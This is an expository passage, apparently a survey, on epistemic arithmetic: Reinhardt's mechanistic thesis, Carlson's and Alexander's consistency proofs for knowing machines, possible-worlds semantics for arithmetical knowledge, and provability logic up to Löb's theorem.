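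The strong mechanistic thesis, K∃e∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e), adds that the agent knows it is a machine. The agent can then go through the same argument, so it knows that there is an e for which φ(e) is true but not known to it. But it does not know this of any particular number, because K(φ(e) ∧ ¬Kφ(e)) leads to a contradiction by lines 6 and 7.

This result is a formal counterpart of a conclusion Gödel drew in a 1951 lecture. As Aldini and colleagues recount, he held that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems, which ask whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In EA, if the agent's knowledge is that of a machine, then φ(e) is absolutely undecidable, and one can write e ∉ W_e as the claim that a certain polynomial equation has no whole-number solution. Gödel added that if a finite rule produced everything humans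 can prove, nobody could know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. Reinhardt's schema and known factivity together would amount to this kind of certainty.

Reinhardt also proved a counterpart of Gödel's second theorem. Suppose a formula ψ is a known upper bound on the agent's knowledge, i.e. the agent knows Kσ → ψ(⌜σ⌝) for every sentence σ. Then the agent cannot know that ψ is consistent, i.e. that ψ never holds of both a sentence and its negation. The proof uses a sentence σ equivalent to Kψ(⌜¬σ⌝), which exists by the diagonal lemma.

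- If σ is true, the agent knows ψ(⌜¬σ⌝), so ψ holds of ¬σ. By introspection the agent also knows σ, so ψ holds of σ. The consistency of ψ therefore implies ¬σ.
- The agent can follow this reasoning, so if it knew that ψ is consistent, it would know ¬σ. By introspection and the known bound it would then know ψ(⌜¬σ⌝), which makes σ true. But ¬σ would also be true, by factivity.

This proof uses introspection twice, so anyone who doubts that principle can reject the result while accepting the refutation of Reinhardt's schema.

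None of these proofs depends on what makes Kφ true. They apply to Carlson's structures, to intuitive provability if it obeys the axioms, and even to the omniscient agent, for which Kφ just means φ. For that agent, however, the result about undecidable truths has a false premise, because no machine lists the numbers x with x ∉ W_x.

### Carlson's consistency proof

A derivation can show that a thesis contradicts EA, but failing to find one does not show that the thesis is consistent with EA. Erasing every K shows that EA itself is consistent, but it turns the strong mechanistic thesis into ∃e∀x(φ ↔ x ∈ W_e), which is false when φ is "x ∉ W_x". A consistency proof for that thesis therefore needs an interpretation on which K differs from truth.

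Carlson used the intended structure of EA plus the thesis. The obstacle is circularity, since factivity is true in that structure only if the whole theory is true, and the theory includes factivity.

Carlson solved this by dividing knowledge into stages, replacing K with operators K^α, which Alexander describes as knowledge after time α. The times are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on up to ω·2, and later by ω·ω and ω^ω. The limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), … is ε₀. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so one can prove a claim for all ordinals by showing that it holds for each ordinal if it holds for all smaller ones.

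In the staged version of the theory, only smaller superscripts may occur inside K^α. The formula K^αφ is true if φ follows from the axioms whose superscripts are all below α. Introspection becomes K^αφ → K^βK^αφ, with β greater than α, because the agent can know only at a later stage that it knew φ at stage α.

Factivity becomes K^αφ → φ, which removes the circularity. This axiom contains α, so it is not among the axioms that determine what the agent knows at stage α. By induction, we can assume that those earlier axioms are all true. If K^αφ is true, φ follows from them, so φ is true. Carlson's induction covers all ordinals below ε₀·ω.

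This proves the staged axioms true, but the original theory has a single K. To return to that theory, Carlson showed that the stages "collapse" at ε₀, ε₀·2, ε₀·3 and so on. When all the superscripts in φ are below ε₀·n, the agent knows φ at stage ε₀·n if and only if it knows φ at stage ε₀·(n+1).

To see why, take a proof of φ that uses later stages. It has finitely many axioms, and so finitely many superscripts. We can replace the superscripts from ε₀·n upwards with ones below ε₀·n that are still above the proof's other superscripts. The axioms come in uniform families, so each altered axiom is again an axiom, and the result is a proof of φ available by stage ε₀·n. Stages after these special ones therefore make no such φ newly provable, so we can erase the superscripts and recover the original axioms, now true of a single K.

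Choosing the replacements is the difficult part. Alexander's *Self-referential theories* extends the method to several agents, and its staged theory includes axioms stating that certain pairs of stages agree. The replacements must preserve these pairs as well as the order of the ordinals. Finding such replacements requires Carlson's earlier result that any finite pattern among the ordinals can be copied below ε₀·n.

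### A weaker version with simpler tools

In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander proves a weaker consistency result that avoids this work on patterns. His stages collapse at multiples of ω instead of ε₀, and the induction only runs through the ordinals below ω·ω. He adds superscripts to the original axioms. For example, K(1=0) → KK(1=0) can become K^ω(1=0) → K^{ω·2}K^ω(1=0). When he moves a proof to earlier stages, he only needs to preserve the order of the superscripts. A proof has finitely many superscripts, and infinitely many ordinals lie between any finite set of ordinals below ω·n and ω·n itself, so there are always enough earlier stages to use.

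In exchange, the agent knows less about its own knowledge. Alexander drops introspection as an axiom. The principle K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) remains true of the agent, but the agent has to know only those instances in which K is nested no more deeply in φ than in ψ. Deeper nesting leads to later superscripts, so if φ has the deeper nesting, the agent may first know φ at a later stage than the one assigned to ψ, too late to use it to derive ψ. Alexander also adds the assigned validity schema.

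Factivity and the agent's knowledge of it both keep their full strength. Alexander finds this surprising, because factivity was the only axiom for which Carlson needed his advanced methods. The theorem covers any agent whose axioms can be listed by a machine and remain true in this staged setting under every extension of the theory. Such an agent remains truthful when we add the axiom that it knows its own factivity.

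### A machine that knows its own code

A machine can know exactly which machine it is if it does not have to know its own factivity, meaning that everything it knows is true. Alexander constructs such a machine in *A machine that knows its own code* using Kleene's recursion theorem, which states that for any computable function f on code numbers, there is some n for which machines n and f(n) list the same set (W_n = W_f(n)).

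The proof resembles that of the diagonal lemma. Let d(x) be the code of a machine that runs program x on input x and, if this produces a number y, then lists W_y. Let v be a program that computes f(d(x)) from x, and let n = d(v). Machine n runs v on v, which produces f(d(v)) = f(n), so machine n lists W_f(n).

For each n, Alexander defines a theory Σ(n) with the following axioms:

- the principles of knowledge, without factivity;
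- the axioms of PA, with induction for formulas containing K;
- ∀x(Kφ ↔ ⟨x,⌜φ⌝⟩ ∈ W_n) for every formula φ with at most x free, where ⟨x,⌜φ⌝⟩ is a number that codes the pair;
- assigned validity;
- Kσ for every axiom σ, including those added by this clause.

The third group implies that machine n lists everything the agent knows. This is false for most choices of n. For instance, if machine n lists nothing, the third group implies that the agent knows nothing, but the last group requires the agent to know arithmetic.

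Alexander finds the right n in three steps.

1. Given n, one can write a program that lists the pairs ⟨m,⌜φ⌝⟩ for which Σ(n) entails φ(m). So a computable function f gives the code of that program.
2. By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which W_f(n) = W_n. For this n, W_n contains exactly the pairs ⟨m,⌜φ⌝⟩ for which Σ(n) entails φ(m).
3. In the intended structure of Σ(n), Kφ is true of m exactly if Σ(n) entails φ(m), which is so exactly if ⟨m,⌜φ⌝⟩ ∈ W_n. The claims about the code are therefore true. The other axioms are true for the reasons that apply to intended structures in general.

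The agent is factive because all of Σ(n) is true in its intended structure. This argument is not circular, because factivity is not an axiom of Σ(n) and the proof that Σ(n) is true does not rely on it. Reinhardt's schema also holds, because for each φ one can use n to compute the code of a machine that lists the numbers m for which ⟨m,⌜φ⌝⟩ is in W_n.

The machine is factive but does not know that it is, since knowing this would lead to the contradiction above. In *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, Alexander presents the same trade-off as a restriction on inferring Kφ from φ. He divides the axioms into those the agent thoroughly trusts and true ones the agent may not know. Factivity belongs to the second group, and one may infer Kφ only if the proof of φ uses no axiom from that group.

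The agent knows Kψ → ψ only for sentences ψ that it already knows. This follows from an argument due to Löb. Suppose the agent knows Kψ → ψ. For this agent, K has an arithmetical equivalent, so the diagonal lemma gives a sentence λ that the agent knows to be equivalent to Kλ → ψ. The agent also knows that if it knows λ, then it knows Kλ by introspection, and hence knows ψ. So it knows Kλ → Kψ, and since it knows Kψ → ψ, it knows Kλ → ψ. This is equivalent to λ, so the agent knows λ. By introspection it knows Kλ, and therefore ψ. For example, the agent does not know 0=1, so it does not know K(0=1) → 0=1, which means it cannot rule out that it knows a contradiction.

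### Several machines

Alexander extends both consistency results to infinitely many machines, each with its own knowledge operator K_i. He arranges the machines in an order with no infinite descending chain, such as 0, 1, 2, …, in which machines 0 to 4 are below machine 5. There are two families of truthful machines:

| | Exact codes that machine i knows | Machines whose factivity machine i knows |
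|---|---|---|
| First family | every machine's, including its own | those below i |
| Second family | those of the machines below i | those below i, and its own |

In the second family, each machine also knows that every machine has some code. A single machine in the first family is like the one constructed with Kleene's theorem, and a single machine in the second is like Carlson's.

The proof for the first family moves up the order. Machine i's axioms include the factivity of the machines below it, and the proof has already shown that those machines are truthful when it reaches i. For the second family, Alexander has to divide each machine's own knowledge into stages, as Carlson did. He does not change the operators for the lower machines, because machine i's axioms contain those machines' exact codes, which would be wrong if the machines changed.

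In both families a higher machine knows truths that a lower one cannot know. Suppose machine j is below machine i, and let e be the code of the set of numbers x for which machine j knows "x ∉ W_x". Machine i knows this code and knows that machine j is factive, so it knows, by the reasoning in line 5 above, that e ∉ W_e and that machine j doesn't know this. There is no contradiction because the two machines have different operators.

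Alexander also shows that the order cannot contain an infinite descending chain if the machines know a little about computable ordinals, which are ordinals that programs can describe by number codes. He measures each machine by the least ordinal greater than every ordinal whose code it can recognise as an ordinal's code. If machine i knows the code and factivity of machine j, it can combine all the ordinals machine j recognises into a larger one, so machine i has the greater measure. An infinite descending chain of machines would therefore produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. The same argument gives a new proof that no such machine can know both its own code and its own factivity, since its measure would have to be greater than itself.

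Without this knowledge of ordinals, both families exist for some orders that have infinite descending chains. Alexander proves this indirectly, without constructing an example. If it were false, one could use the existence of such machines to define, using only arithmetic and arithmetical truth, which listable orders have no infinite descending chain. That property is known to be too complex for any such definition.

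### How far a consistency result reaches

Adding axioms to a theory preserves its refutations but can make a consistent theory inconsistent. Someone who thinks intuitive provability obeys more principles than those of EA can therefore still rely on the refutation of Reinhardt's schema. To rely on Carlson's theorem, they would have to show that the thesis is also consistent with the extra principles.

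The EA axioms neither prove nor refute the strong mechanistic thesis, because they hold both in Carlson's structure, where the thesis is true, and for the omniscient agent, for whom it is false. Carlson's theorem shows that the thesis cannot be refuted from these axioms alone, but not that human mathematicians, or any other agents of interest, could know that they are machines. Showing that would require an interpretation of K that fits those agents and a proof that the thesis is true under it.

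### What the glosses add

"I am a machine and I know which one" is a loose translation of Reinhardt's schema. The translation describes a single machine that accounts for everything the agent knows, whereas the schema has a separate e for each formula φ, which is the code of a set of numbers. Alexander's machine knows a single code n for all its knowledge, but this comes from the axioms of Σ(n), which are stronger than the schema.

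The gloss on the strong mechanistic thesis, "I know that I am a machine, but not which one", has a similar problem, because nothing in the formula corresponds to "but not which one". The refutation of Reinhardt's schema justifies those words, so they depend on the agent knowing its own factivity. Aldini and colleagues also report a more careful version by Carlson, in which the agent knows that a machine can list the x for which the agent knows φ(x).

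Aldini and colleagues propose a further interpretation, that if a machine knows which universal machine it is (one that can run any program when given its code), it also knows that its knowledge is factive. This interpretation needs closer examination. They work with EA without known factivity and add Reinhardt's schema, as Alexander does. They take φ(x) to be "program x returns 1 on input x". Substituting e for x, they derive K(Kφ(e) → φ(e)), so the agent knows one instance of its own factivity.

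The derivation works only if program e returns 1 for exactly the numbers in W_e. On that convention, φ(x) amounts to "x ∈ W_x", the formula used in another version of the argument. The schema gives K(Kφ(e) ↔ e ∈ W_e). Since φ(e) is the sentence e ∈ W_e, this is K(Kφ(e) ↔ φ(e)), and the left-to-right half of the biconditional, Kφ(e) → φ(e), is the instance of factivity. The result is correct, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the one stated in the gloss.

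The derivation never uses the assumption that the agent is a universal machine. The number e codes the set of numbers x for which the agent knows x ∈ W_x. That set is a small part of what the agent knows, so e is not the agent's own code.

The agent also has this awareness for some inputs other than e, although Aldini and colleagues think it loses it for them. Suppose m is the code of a machine that lists every number. Then m ∈ W_m, and PA can prove this by following the machine's computation until m appears. The agent therefore knows φ(m), and so it also knows Kφ(m) → φ(m). By Löb's argument, the same is true of e in Alexander's machine, where the agent knows Kφ(e) → φ(e) only because it already knows φ(e).

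The gloss fails for other formulas. Let φ(x) be "x ∉ W_x", and let e now be the code that the schema provides for this formula. Alexander's machine knows its own code but does not know Kφ(e) → φ(e), because if it did, the seven-line derivation would produce a contradiction. So knowing which machine it is does not give the agent knowledge of its factivity, whether or not it is universal.

An earlier abstract, in the *Preliminary Proceedings* (2015) of HaPoC, a conference on the history and philosophy of computing, gives a stronger interpretation, in which the agent "is a factive TM" (Turing machine) and knows which one, provided it is universal. If this means only that the agent is factive, Alexander's machine already satisfies it without the universality condition, but if it means that the agent knows it is factive, Reinhardt's refutation rules it out.

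### Which results go beyond deduction?

Aldini and colleagues are wrong about which theorems go beyond formal deduction. They hold that only Alexander's theorem does, because it appeals to Church's Thesis.

Alexander appeals to Church's Thesis for convenience. In *A machine that knows its own code*, he describes the theory whose consequences the program has to list, then uses the thesis to conclude that the function f is computable. He could have written out the program instead. In *Self-referential theories*, he obtains the corresponding function from the s-m-n theorem, a standard result about computing codes of programs from parameters, and doesn't mention Church's Thesis at this step. His theorem therefore does not depend on an informal claim about what people can calculate.

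Carlson proved his theorem by reasoning about EA from outside, using a structure and an induction on ordinals. The proof could not be carried out in EA, which proves no more arithmetic than PA and so cannot prove its own consistency, let alone that of EA with an added thesis. Alexander's theorem has the same form, but its proof uses Kleene's theorem instead of ordinals. Reinhardt's refutation, by contrast, takes place entirely within EA.

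## Can possible worlds interpret a machine's knowledge of arithmetic?

The most common way to give a knowledge operator truth conditions uses possible worlds. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every situation that its information does not rule out. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed this idea for knowledge, using structures now named after the logician Saul Kripke. These structures account well for the S4 principles, but a difficulty arises when the agent's knowledge includes arithmetic.

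### Frames and the axioms of knowledge

A Kripke frame is a set of worlds and an accessibility relation between them. Achilleos (2026), in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem*, describes the worlds accessible from a world w as those that an agent at w considers possible. A Kripke model also specifies which simple sentences are true at each world. Negation and the other connectives work as usual within a world, and Kφ is true at w exactly if φ is true at every world accessible from w.

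Suppose there are two worlds, w and v, each accessible only from the other, and a sentence p that is true at v and false at w. Then Kp is true at w, because p is true at v. But p is false at w, so factivity fails there. Introspection also fails at w, because p is false at w, which makes Kp false at v and therefore KKp false at w. If each world is also accessible from itself, Kp is false at both worlds, and both principles hold for every sentence.

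Factivity corresponds to reflexivity, meaning that every world is accessible from itself. If w is accessible from itself and Kφ is true at w, then φ is true at w. If w is not accessible from itself, we can let p be true at exactly the worlds accessible from w, and then Kp is true at w but p is false there.

Introspection corresponds to transitivity, meaning that any world accessible in two steps is also accessible in one. With transitivity, if Kφ is true at w, then φ is true at every world two steps from w. Kφ is therefore true at every world one step away, so KKφ is true at w. Someone who doubts introspection can doubt transitivity for the same reasons.

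### Logical omniscience

The principle K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) holds in every Kripke model, whatever the accessibility relation, because if φ → ψ and φ are true at every accessible world, so is ψ. Logical truths are true at every world, so the agent knows them all, and it therefore also knows every consequence of what it knows. This property is called logical omniscience.

Epistemic Arithmetic (EA) already includes logical omniscience, because its founders read K as what the agent could come to know. Logical omniscience is less plausible for knowledge that an agent already has. This matters for Horsten's modal-epistemic arithmetic, which replaces K with "it is possible that P", where P means "some mathematician has a proof that". Horsten proved that if EA proves a sentence, this theory proves its translation, and Heylen (2013) proves the converse in *Modal-Epistemic Arithmetic and the Problem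 of Quantifying In*. But if we interpret P using accessible worlds, mathematicians have already proved every logical truth, whereas the axioms require only that they could.

Hintikka offered two replies to the problem of logical omniscience, and the logician M. J. Cresswell offered another. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's replies fail. He thinks Cresswell's reply can be repaired, but that it then becomes a sentential model of knowledge, a kind of model that defenders of possible worlds often criticise.

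### Ordinary numbers at every world

Each world needs a domain of objects for the quantifiers to range over. For arithmetic, the obvious choice is to give every world the natural numbers with ordinary addition and multiplication.

Every arithmetical sentence then has the same truth value at every world, because that value depends only on the numbers and the operations. If the sentence is true, it is true at all accessible worlds, so the agent knows it. The same holds for sentences that contain K. If φ has the same truth value at every world, then by reflexivity Kφ has that value at every world too, and we can repeat this step for longer formulas. So however many worlds the model has, Kφ is equivalent to φ throughout the language of EA, which is the omniscient reading of K.

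No machine could have such an agent's knowledge. Let φ(x) be "x ∉ W_x". The agent knows φ(n) if and only if n is not in W_n, and no machine can list exactly the numbers n that satisfy this condition. The formula ∃e∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e) is therefore false at every world. The strong mechanistic thesis implies this formula by factivity, so the thesis is also false at every world.

Heylen reports that Shapiro presented this difficulty as a dilemma in 1985. Suppose the agent can know neither ψ nor ¬ψ, where ψ is a sentence of arithmetic. Then ψ is true at one accessible world and false at another, so at least one of these worlds does not interpret arithmetic in the standard way. Shapiro objected that such a world is not a real alternative for the agent, because mathematicians who wonder whether ψ is true are not wondering what its symbols mean. But if we exclude such worlds, the agent knows every arithmetical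 truth.

The intended structures that Alexander takes from Carlson avoid the dilemma. They contain only the ordinary numbers, but what the agent knows in them depends on what a theory T entails. Entailment, in turn, depends on structures of the base logic, which may contain nonstandard numbers. Nonstandard structures therefore help determine what the agent knows without having to count as ways the world might be.

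### Worlds with nonstandard numbers

PA has models other than the natural numbers. If we add to PA a new name c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on, any finite number of the new axioms are true in the natural numbers when c names a large enough number. By compactness, some structure therefore satisfies PA and all the new axioms. It contains the natural numbers followed by others larger than all of them.

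An arithmetical sentence can be true in one nonstandard model and false in another. If PA does not prove a sentence, that sentence is false in some model of PA. In some models, for example, a nonstandard number satisfies the formula "x is the code of a PA-proof of 0=1". That number does not code an actual proof, because the codes of actual proofs are ordinary numbers.

We can use the models of PA as worlds and make v accessible from w when v is an end-extension of w, meaning that v keeps the numbers of w as they are and adds any new ones after them. Hamkins (2018), in *The Modal Logic of Arithmetic Potentialism and the Universal Algorithm*, studies systems of this kind. His subject is potentialism, roughly the view that the numbers are never all given at once, but his result is relevant here. He shows that the propositional modal principles that hold for all arithmetical statements about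 given numbers are exactly those of S4.

If we read his operator as K, the agent is no longer omniscient. Every model of PA is isomorphic to an end-extension of the ordinary numbers, so an arithmetical sentence is true at every world accessible from the ordinary numbers exactly when PA proves it. A machine can list these sentences, which are exactly the ones the agent knows in the intended structure of EA.

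The growing domains also explain why EA omits the Barcan formula, ∀xKφ → K∀xφ. The agent may know φ of every number at its own world while φ is false of a new number at an accessible world. EA does prove the converse, which holds because the old numbers still exist at accessible worlds. If all worlds had the same domain, the Barcan formula would hold too.

One problem, which Shapiro identified, is that infinitely long "proofs" in some worlds are the only reason the agent doesn't know that PA is consistent. Another is that the agent no longer knows induction for all formulas containing K, which EA requires. Let C(x) be the statement that the axioms of PA with codes below x are consistent. PA proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on separately, so KC(x) is true of every ordinary number at every world. Take a nonstandard world where "PA is consistent" is true, and let x be any nonstandard number in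 it. The axioms with codes below x include all the actual axioms of PA. By Gödel's second theorem, applied inside this world, they do not prove their own consistency, and from this one can construct an end-extension where C(x) is false. At this world, then, KC(x) is true of 0, and of S(x) whenever it is true of x, but it is not true of every number, so induction fails for KC(x).

Other accessibility relations between models of PA give different operators. Henk, in *Kripke Models Built from Models of Arithmetic*, defines relations for which φ is true at all accessible worlds exactly when "PA proves φ" is true at the starting world. These relations suit a provability operator better than K. If "PA proves 0=1" is true at a world, no world is accessible from it, because 0=1 is false in every model of PA. K(0=1) would then be true at that world, and factivity would fail.

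### Impossible worlds and lists of sentences

Another option is to keep the ordinary numbers at every possible world and add impossible worlds, an idea that Heylen traces to Veikko Rantala. At an impossible world, the model assigns a truth value directly to each formula, and these values need not obey logic or arithmetic. Kφ is true at a possible world if φ is true at every accessible world, possible or impossible. An agent therefore doesn't know a true sentence of the form e ∉ W_e if the sentence is false at some accessible impossible world. Factivity still holds at possible worlds as long as each is accessible from itself.

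This freedom creates the opposite problem, which Heylen calls logical incompetence. Nothing in the definition ensures that the agent can come to know even simple logical truths, so one has to choose the impossible worlds with care. For EA, given a theory T that is true in its intended structure, one can use a possible world with the ordinary numbers and an impossible world where exactly the consequences of T are true. If both are accessible from the possible world, Kφ is true there exactly if φ is true and T entails φ. Since T is true, this reduces to "T entails φ", which is the clause in Carlson's structures, and the impossible world serves only to list the consequences of T.

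*Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* discusses Kripke semantics for the theory of knowledge as a related topic, but Carlson's consistency proof relies on stages of knowledge instead.

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced awareness models, which explicitly list the formulas of which an agent is aware. Kφ is true if φ is true at all accessible worlds and is on the list. If every world has the ordinary numbers, an arithmetical sentence meets the first condition whenever it is true, so the list alone determines which arithmetical truths the agent knows.

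Horsten gave a similar semantics for his modal-epistemic arithmetic. Each world is a possible situation in which a mathematician has proved a collection of statements, and Pφ is true there if φ is in the collection. The ordinary numbers exist in every situation, but a collection can leave out arithmetical truths, so these models escape Shapiro's dilemma. For any two accessible situations, there must be a third whose collection includes everything that follows from both collections. This ensures that whatever follows from provable statements is provable, but only because the condition is stipulated.

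Heylen finds a mistake in the treatment of quantifiers. For some number x, it should be possible to prove "x is F or x is not F". But the collections contain only sentences, and "x is F or x is not F" has a free variable, so it belongs to none of them. Heylen instead defines what the agent knows relative to an assignment of values to variables, and requires, as Carlson's base logic does, that replacing x by y makes no difference when x and y have the same value.

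Heylen also thinks Horsten should not have restricted the models to ordinary numbers. In such models, ∀xφ(x) follows from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, although no proof can use infinitely many premises. He therefore recommends allowing nonstandard numbers too, so that what follows in the models matches what one can prove.

### Different ways of picking out a number

An agent's knowledge about a number can depend on how the agent picks it out. Rudolf Carnap's approach can represent this by letting variables stand for individual concepts, which are functions that assign an object to each world. For example, "the number of planets" picks out 8 at the actual world and might pick out 9 at another. Similarly, in Horsten's Carnapian Epistemic Arithmetic, variables inside K range over terms that denote numbers.

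Heylen (2009), in *Carnapian Modal and Epistemic Arithmetic*, proves that Carnap's logic of concepts breaks down if one adds the usual induction axiom. The theory then proves φ → Kφ for every φ. In outline, the proof has three steps:

1. Consider the claim that x is either known to be 0 or, for some y, known to be the successor of y. This is true of 0, since the agent knows 0=0. If it is true of x, it is also true of S(x). By induction, it is true of every x.
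2. A second induction uses this result to show that x=y → K(x=y) for all x and y.
3. The language contains descriptions, such as "the x such that x=1 and φ", which denote a default number if nothing fits. Let the default be 0, and call this description t. If φ is true, then t=1, so by step 2 the agent knows that t=1. It also knows that t would be 0 if φ were false, so it knows φ.

Heylen takes the last step from a theorem of Dagfinn Føllesdal. EA also proves x=y → K(x=y), but this causes no trouble in EA because its variables stand for numbers and it has no terms like t.

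The mistake is in the first step. Suppose a concept picks out 1 at one accessible world and 0 at another. The agent does not know that the concept's value is 0, and there is no y for which the agent knows that this value is the successor of y. Induction covers only 0 and what can be reached from it by taking successors, but the conclusion was supposed to hold for every concept.

Heylen therefore strengthens the premises of induction. The property must hold of every x equal to 0, and if it holds of everything equal to x, it must hold of everything equal to S(x). He proves that this version is valid and that the collapse does not follow from it. Horsten had suggested weakening the conclusion instead, so that each number has the property under at least one way of picking it out, and Heylen sees no reason to prefer his own solution to Horsten's.

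In both versions, the agent is still omniscient about arithmetic. Heylen shows that there is no collapse by using a model with two worlds and a predicate that is true of 2 at one world and of 3 at the other. The agent does not know that 2 has this property. But both worlds contain the ordinary numbers, so it still knows every truth of pure arithmetic.

### Knowing the value of a number

Possible worlds work well when the agent does not know a quantity but the arithmetic is not in question. *Knowing-Value Logic with Successor Arithmetic* (Wang, 2026) studies such cases. In its logic, an agent knows the value of a constant c if c has the same value at every world the agent considers possible.

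In one of Wang's puzzles, Anne and Bill each hear one of two consecutive natural numbers. Anne says she does not know Bill's number, and Bill says he does not know hers. Anne then says she now knows his, and Bill says he knows hers. We can treat each possible pair of numbers as a world and remove the worlds that each statement rules out. Anne's first statement rules out 0 for her number, and Bill's then rules out 0 and 1 for his. Anne can now work out Bill's number only if hers is 1, which makes his 2, or if hers is 2, which makes his 3, so one of the numbers must be 2.

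Wang also compares ordinary and nonstandard numbers. Suppose an agent knows the value of c, but does not know that c=0, does not know that c=1, and so on for every ordinary number. Any finite number of these statements can be true together, but they can all be true only if c can have a nonstandard value. So no sound system with finite proofs can derive everything that follows from an infinite set of premises about the ordinary numbers. Wang gives a system that derives everything that follows from infinite sets of premises over nonstandard models, and it also proves every individual formula that is valid over the ordinary numbers.

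The language has 0 and the successor function, but no quantifiers, addition or multiplication. Even with quantifiers, the arithmetic of successor alone has axioms that prove or refute every sentence, so nonstandard numbers cannot make an agent ignorant of an arithmetical truth. They can in PA because, by Gödel's theorem, its axioms neither prove nor refute some sentences.

### Worlds as states of a machine

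In the 1980s, the computer scientist Stanley Rosenschein gave accessibility a concrete meaning for robots. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi developed the approach in their textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995). A machine's local state is the information it holds at a given moment, such as the contents of its memory. A global state consists of the local states of all the machines in a system and the state of their environment. A machine knows φ if φ is true in every possible global state in which the machine has its current local state.

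For example, suppose a thermostat's switch is on only when the room is below 18 degrees. If the switch is on, the thermostat knows that the room is cold, because the room is cold in every possible global state where the switch is on. If the sensor can stick, the switch is also on in some possible states where the room is warm, so the thermostat no longer knows that the room is cold. Similarly, if messages can get lost, a computer that has sent a message but received no acknowledgement may be in the same local state whether or not the message arrived, so it does not know that the message arrived.

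This interpretation explains how a machine can have knowledge without storing sentences, and why that knowledge depends on how the whole system works. It also justifies the S4 principles. Two global states are related when the machine has the same local state in both. This relation is reflexive, which gives factivity, and transitive, which gives introspection.

However, the machine still knows every truth of arithmetic, because these truths hold in every global state. The thermostat therefore knows n ∉ W_n for every n for which this is true. No machine can list everything the thermostat knows, so ∃e∀x(Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e) is false of it, even though it is a simple machine. The formula requires that a machine can list what the knower knows, not that the knower is a mechanical device.

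Allowing nonstandard arithmetic in some global states would not make the device a knowing machine in Carlson's sense either. Having the same local state is a symmetric relation, so a machine that does not know φ knows that it does not. So for every φ, the machine would know either φ or ¬Kφ, but not both. As with Moore's ideal agent, no machine could list all this knowledge if it included PA.

Fagin and his co-authors also define algorithmic knowledge. The local state includes an algorithm, and the machine knows φ if the algorithm outputs "yes" on input φ. Such a machine can fail to know arithmetical truths, and its knowledge is factive if the algorithm outputs "yes" only for truths. But the truth of Kφ then depends on the algorithm's output instead of on what is true in other global states, much as the truth of Kφ in Carlson's structures depends on what a theory entails.

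## What does a provability operator mean?

The provability operator □ is interpreted in arithmetic, where □φ means that φ has a proof in a fixed theory, usually Peano arithmetic (PA). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, provability in a fixed theory has a single, unproblematic meaning, unlike necessity and knowledge. Kripke frames help logicians work out which principles □ obeys, but they do not determine what it means.

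### Translating □ into arithmetic

Proofs, like sentences, have code numbers. Let Proof(y,x) be an arithmetical formula meaning that y is the code of a PA-proof of the sentence with code x. One can check by calculation whether two given numbers satisfy it. Prov(x) abbreviates ∃y Proof(y,x), which means that the sentence with code x has a PA-proof.

Formulas of provability logic are built from letters such as p and q and the symbol ⊥, which stands for a contradiction. A realization assigns an arithmetical sentence to each letter. It replaces ⊥ with 0=1, keeps the logical connectives, and replaces □φ with Prov(⌜φ*⌝), where φ* is the translation of φ. For example, ¬□⊥ becomes the statement that PA is consistent, and □¬□⊥ becomes the statement that PA proves its own consistency. ◊φ stands for ¬□¬φ, which means that φ is consistent with PA.

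The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even formulas with one modal operator inside another, such as □◊p → □⊥, have a clear arithmetical meaning. Quine's suspicion that nobody knew what modal symbols meant therefore does not apply to □.

The translation turns the operator into a predicate of code numbers, so the diagonal lemma applies to it. Prov(x) still avoids the contradiction that arises for Know(x), because PA does not prove every sentence of the form "if PA proves ψ, then ψ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves such a sentence only if it also proves ψ.

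### The derivability conditions and Löb's theorem

David Hilbert and Paul Bernays listed conditions on provability predicates in 1939, and Löb later simplified them. If □φ also abbreviates Prov(⌜φ⌝) for arithmetical sentences φ, the conditions are:

- Necessitation: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ.
- Distribution: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Internal necessitation: PA proves □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because a proof of φ has a code n, and PA can verify by calculation that n codes a proof of φ. Distribution holds because appending a proof of φ to a proof of φ → ψ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and PA can describe this operation on code numbers. Internal necessitation is harder to prove because the argument for necessitation must be carried out inside PA. The usual formula Prov(x) satisfies these conditions, but some other formulas true of exactly the same numbers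 do not.

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is provably equivalent in PA to □H, the statement that PA proves H. Gödel's sentence G, which is equivalent to its own unprovability, is true and unprovable, but the answer for H isn't obvious. Löb proved three years later that, for any sentence ψ, if PA proves □ψ → ψ, then PA proves ψ. Since PA proves □H → H, it proves H.

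To prove the theorem, suppose that PA proves □ψ → ψ. PA then proves each of the following lines.

1. λ ↔ (□λ → ψ), for some sentence λ. The diagonal lemma provides λ.
2. □(λ → (□λ → ψ)), by necessitation from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □λ → □(□λ → ψ), by distribution.
4. □λ → (□□λ → □ψ), by distribution again.
5. □λ → □□λ, by internal necessitation.
6. □λ → □ψ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □λ → ψ, from line 6 and the assumption □ψ → ψ.
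8. λ, from lines 1 and 7.
9. □λ, by necessitation.
10. ψ, from lines 7 and 9.

The same argument limited what Alexander's machine could know about its own factivity. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves ψ, then ψ" only when it already proves ψ. Every such conditional is still true, because all the theorems of PA are true. If ψ is 0=1, Löb's theorem yields Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because □(0=1) → 0=1 is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

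PA can also carry out a version of this proof itself, so it proves □(□ψ → ψ) → □ψ for every sentence ψ.

### The logic GL

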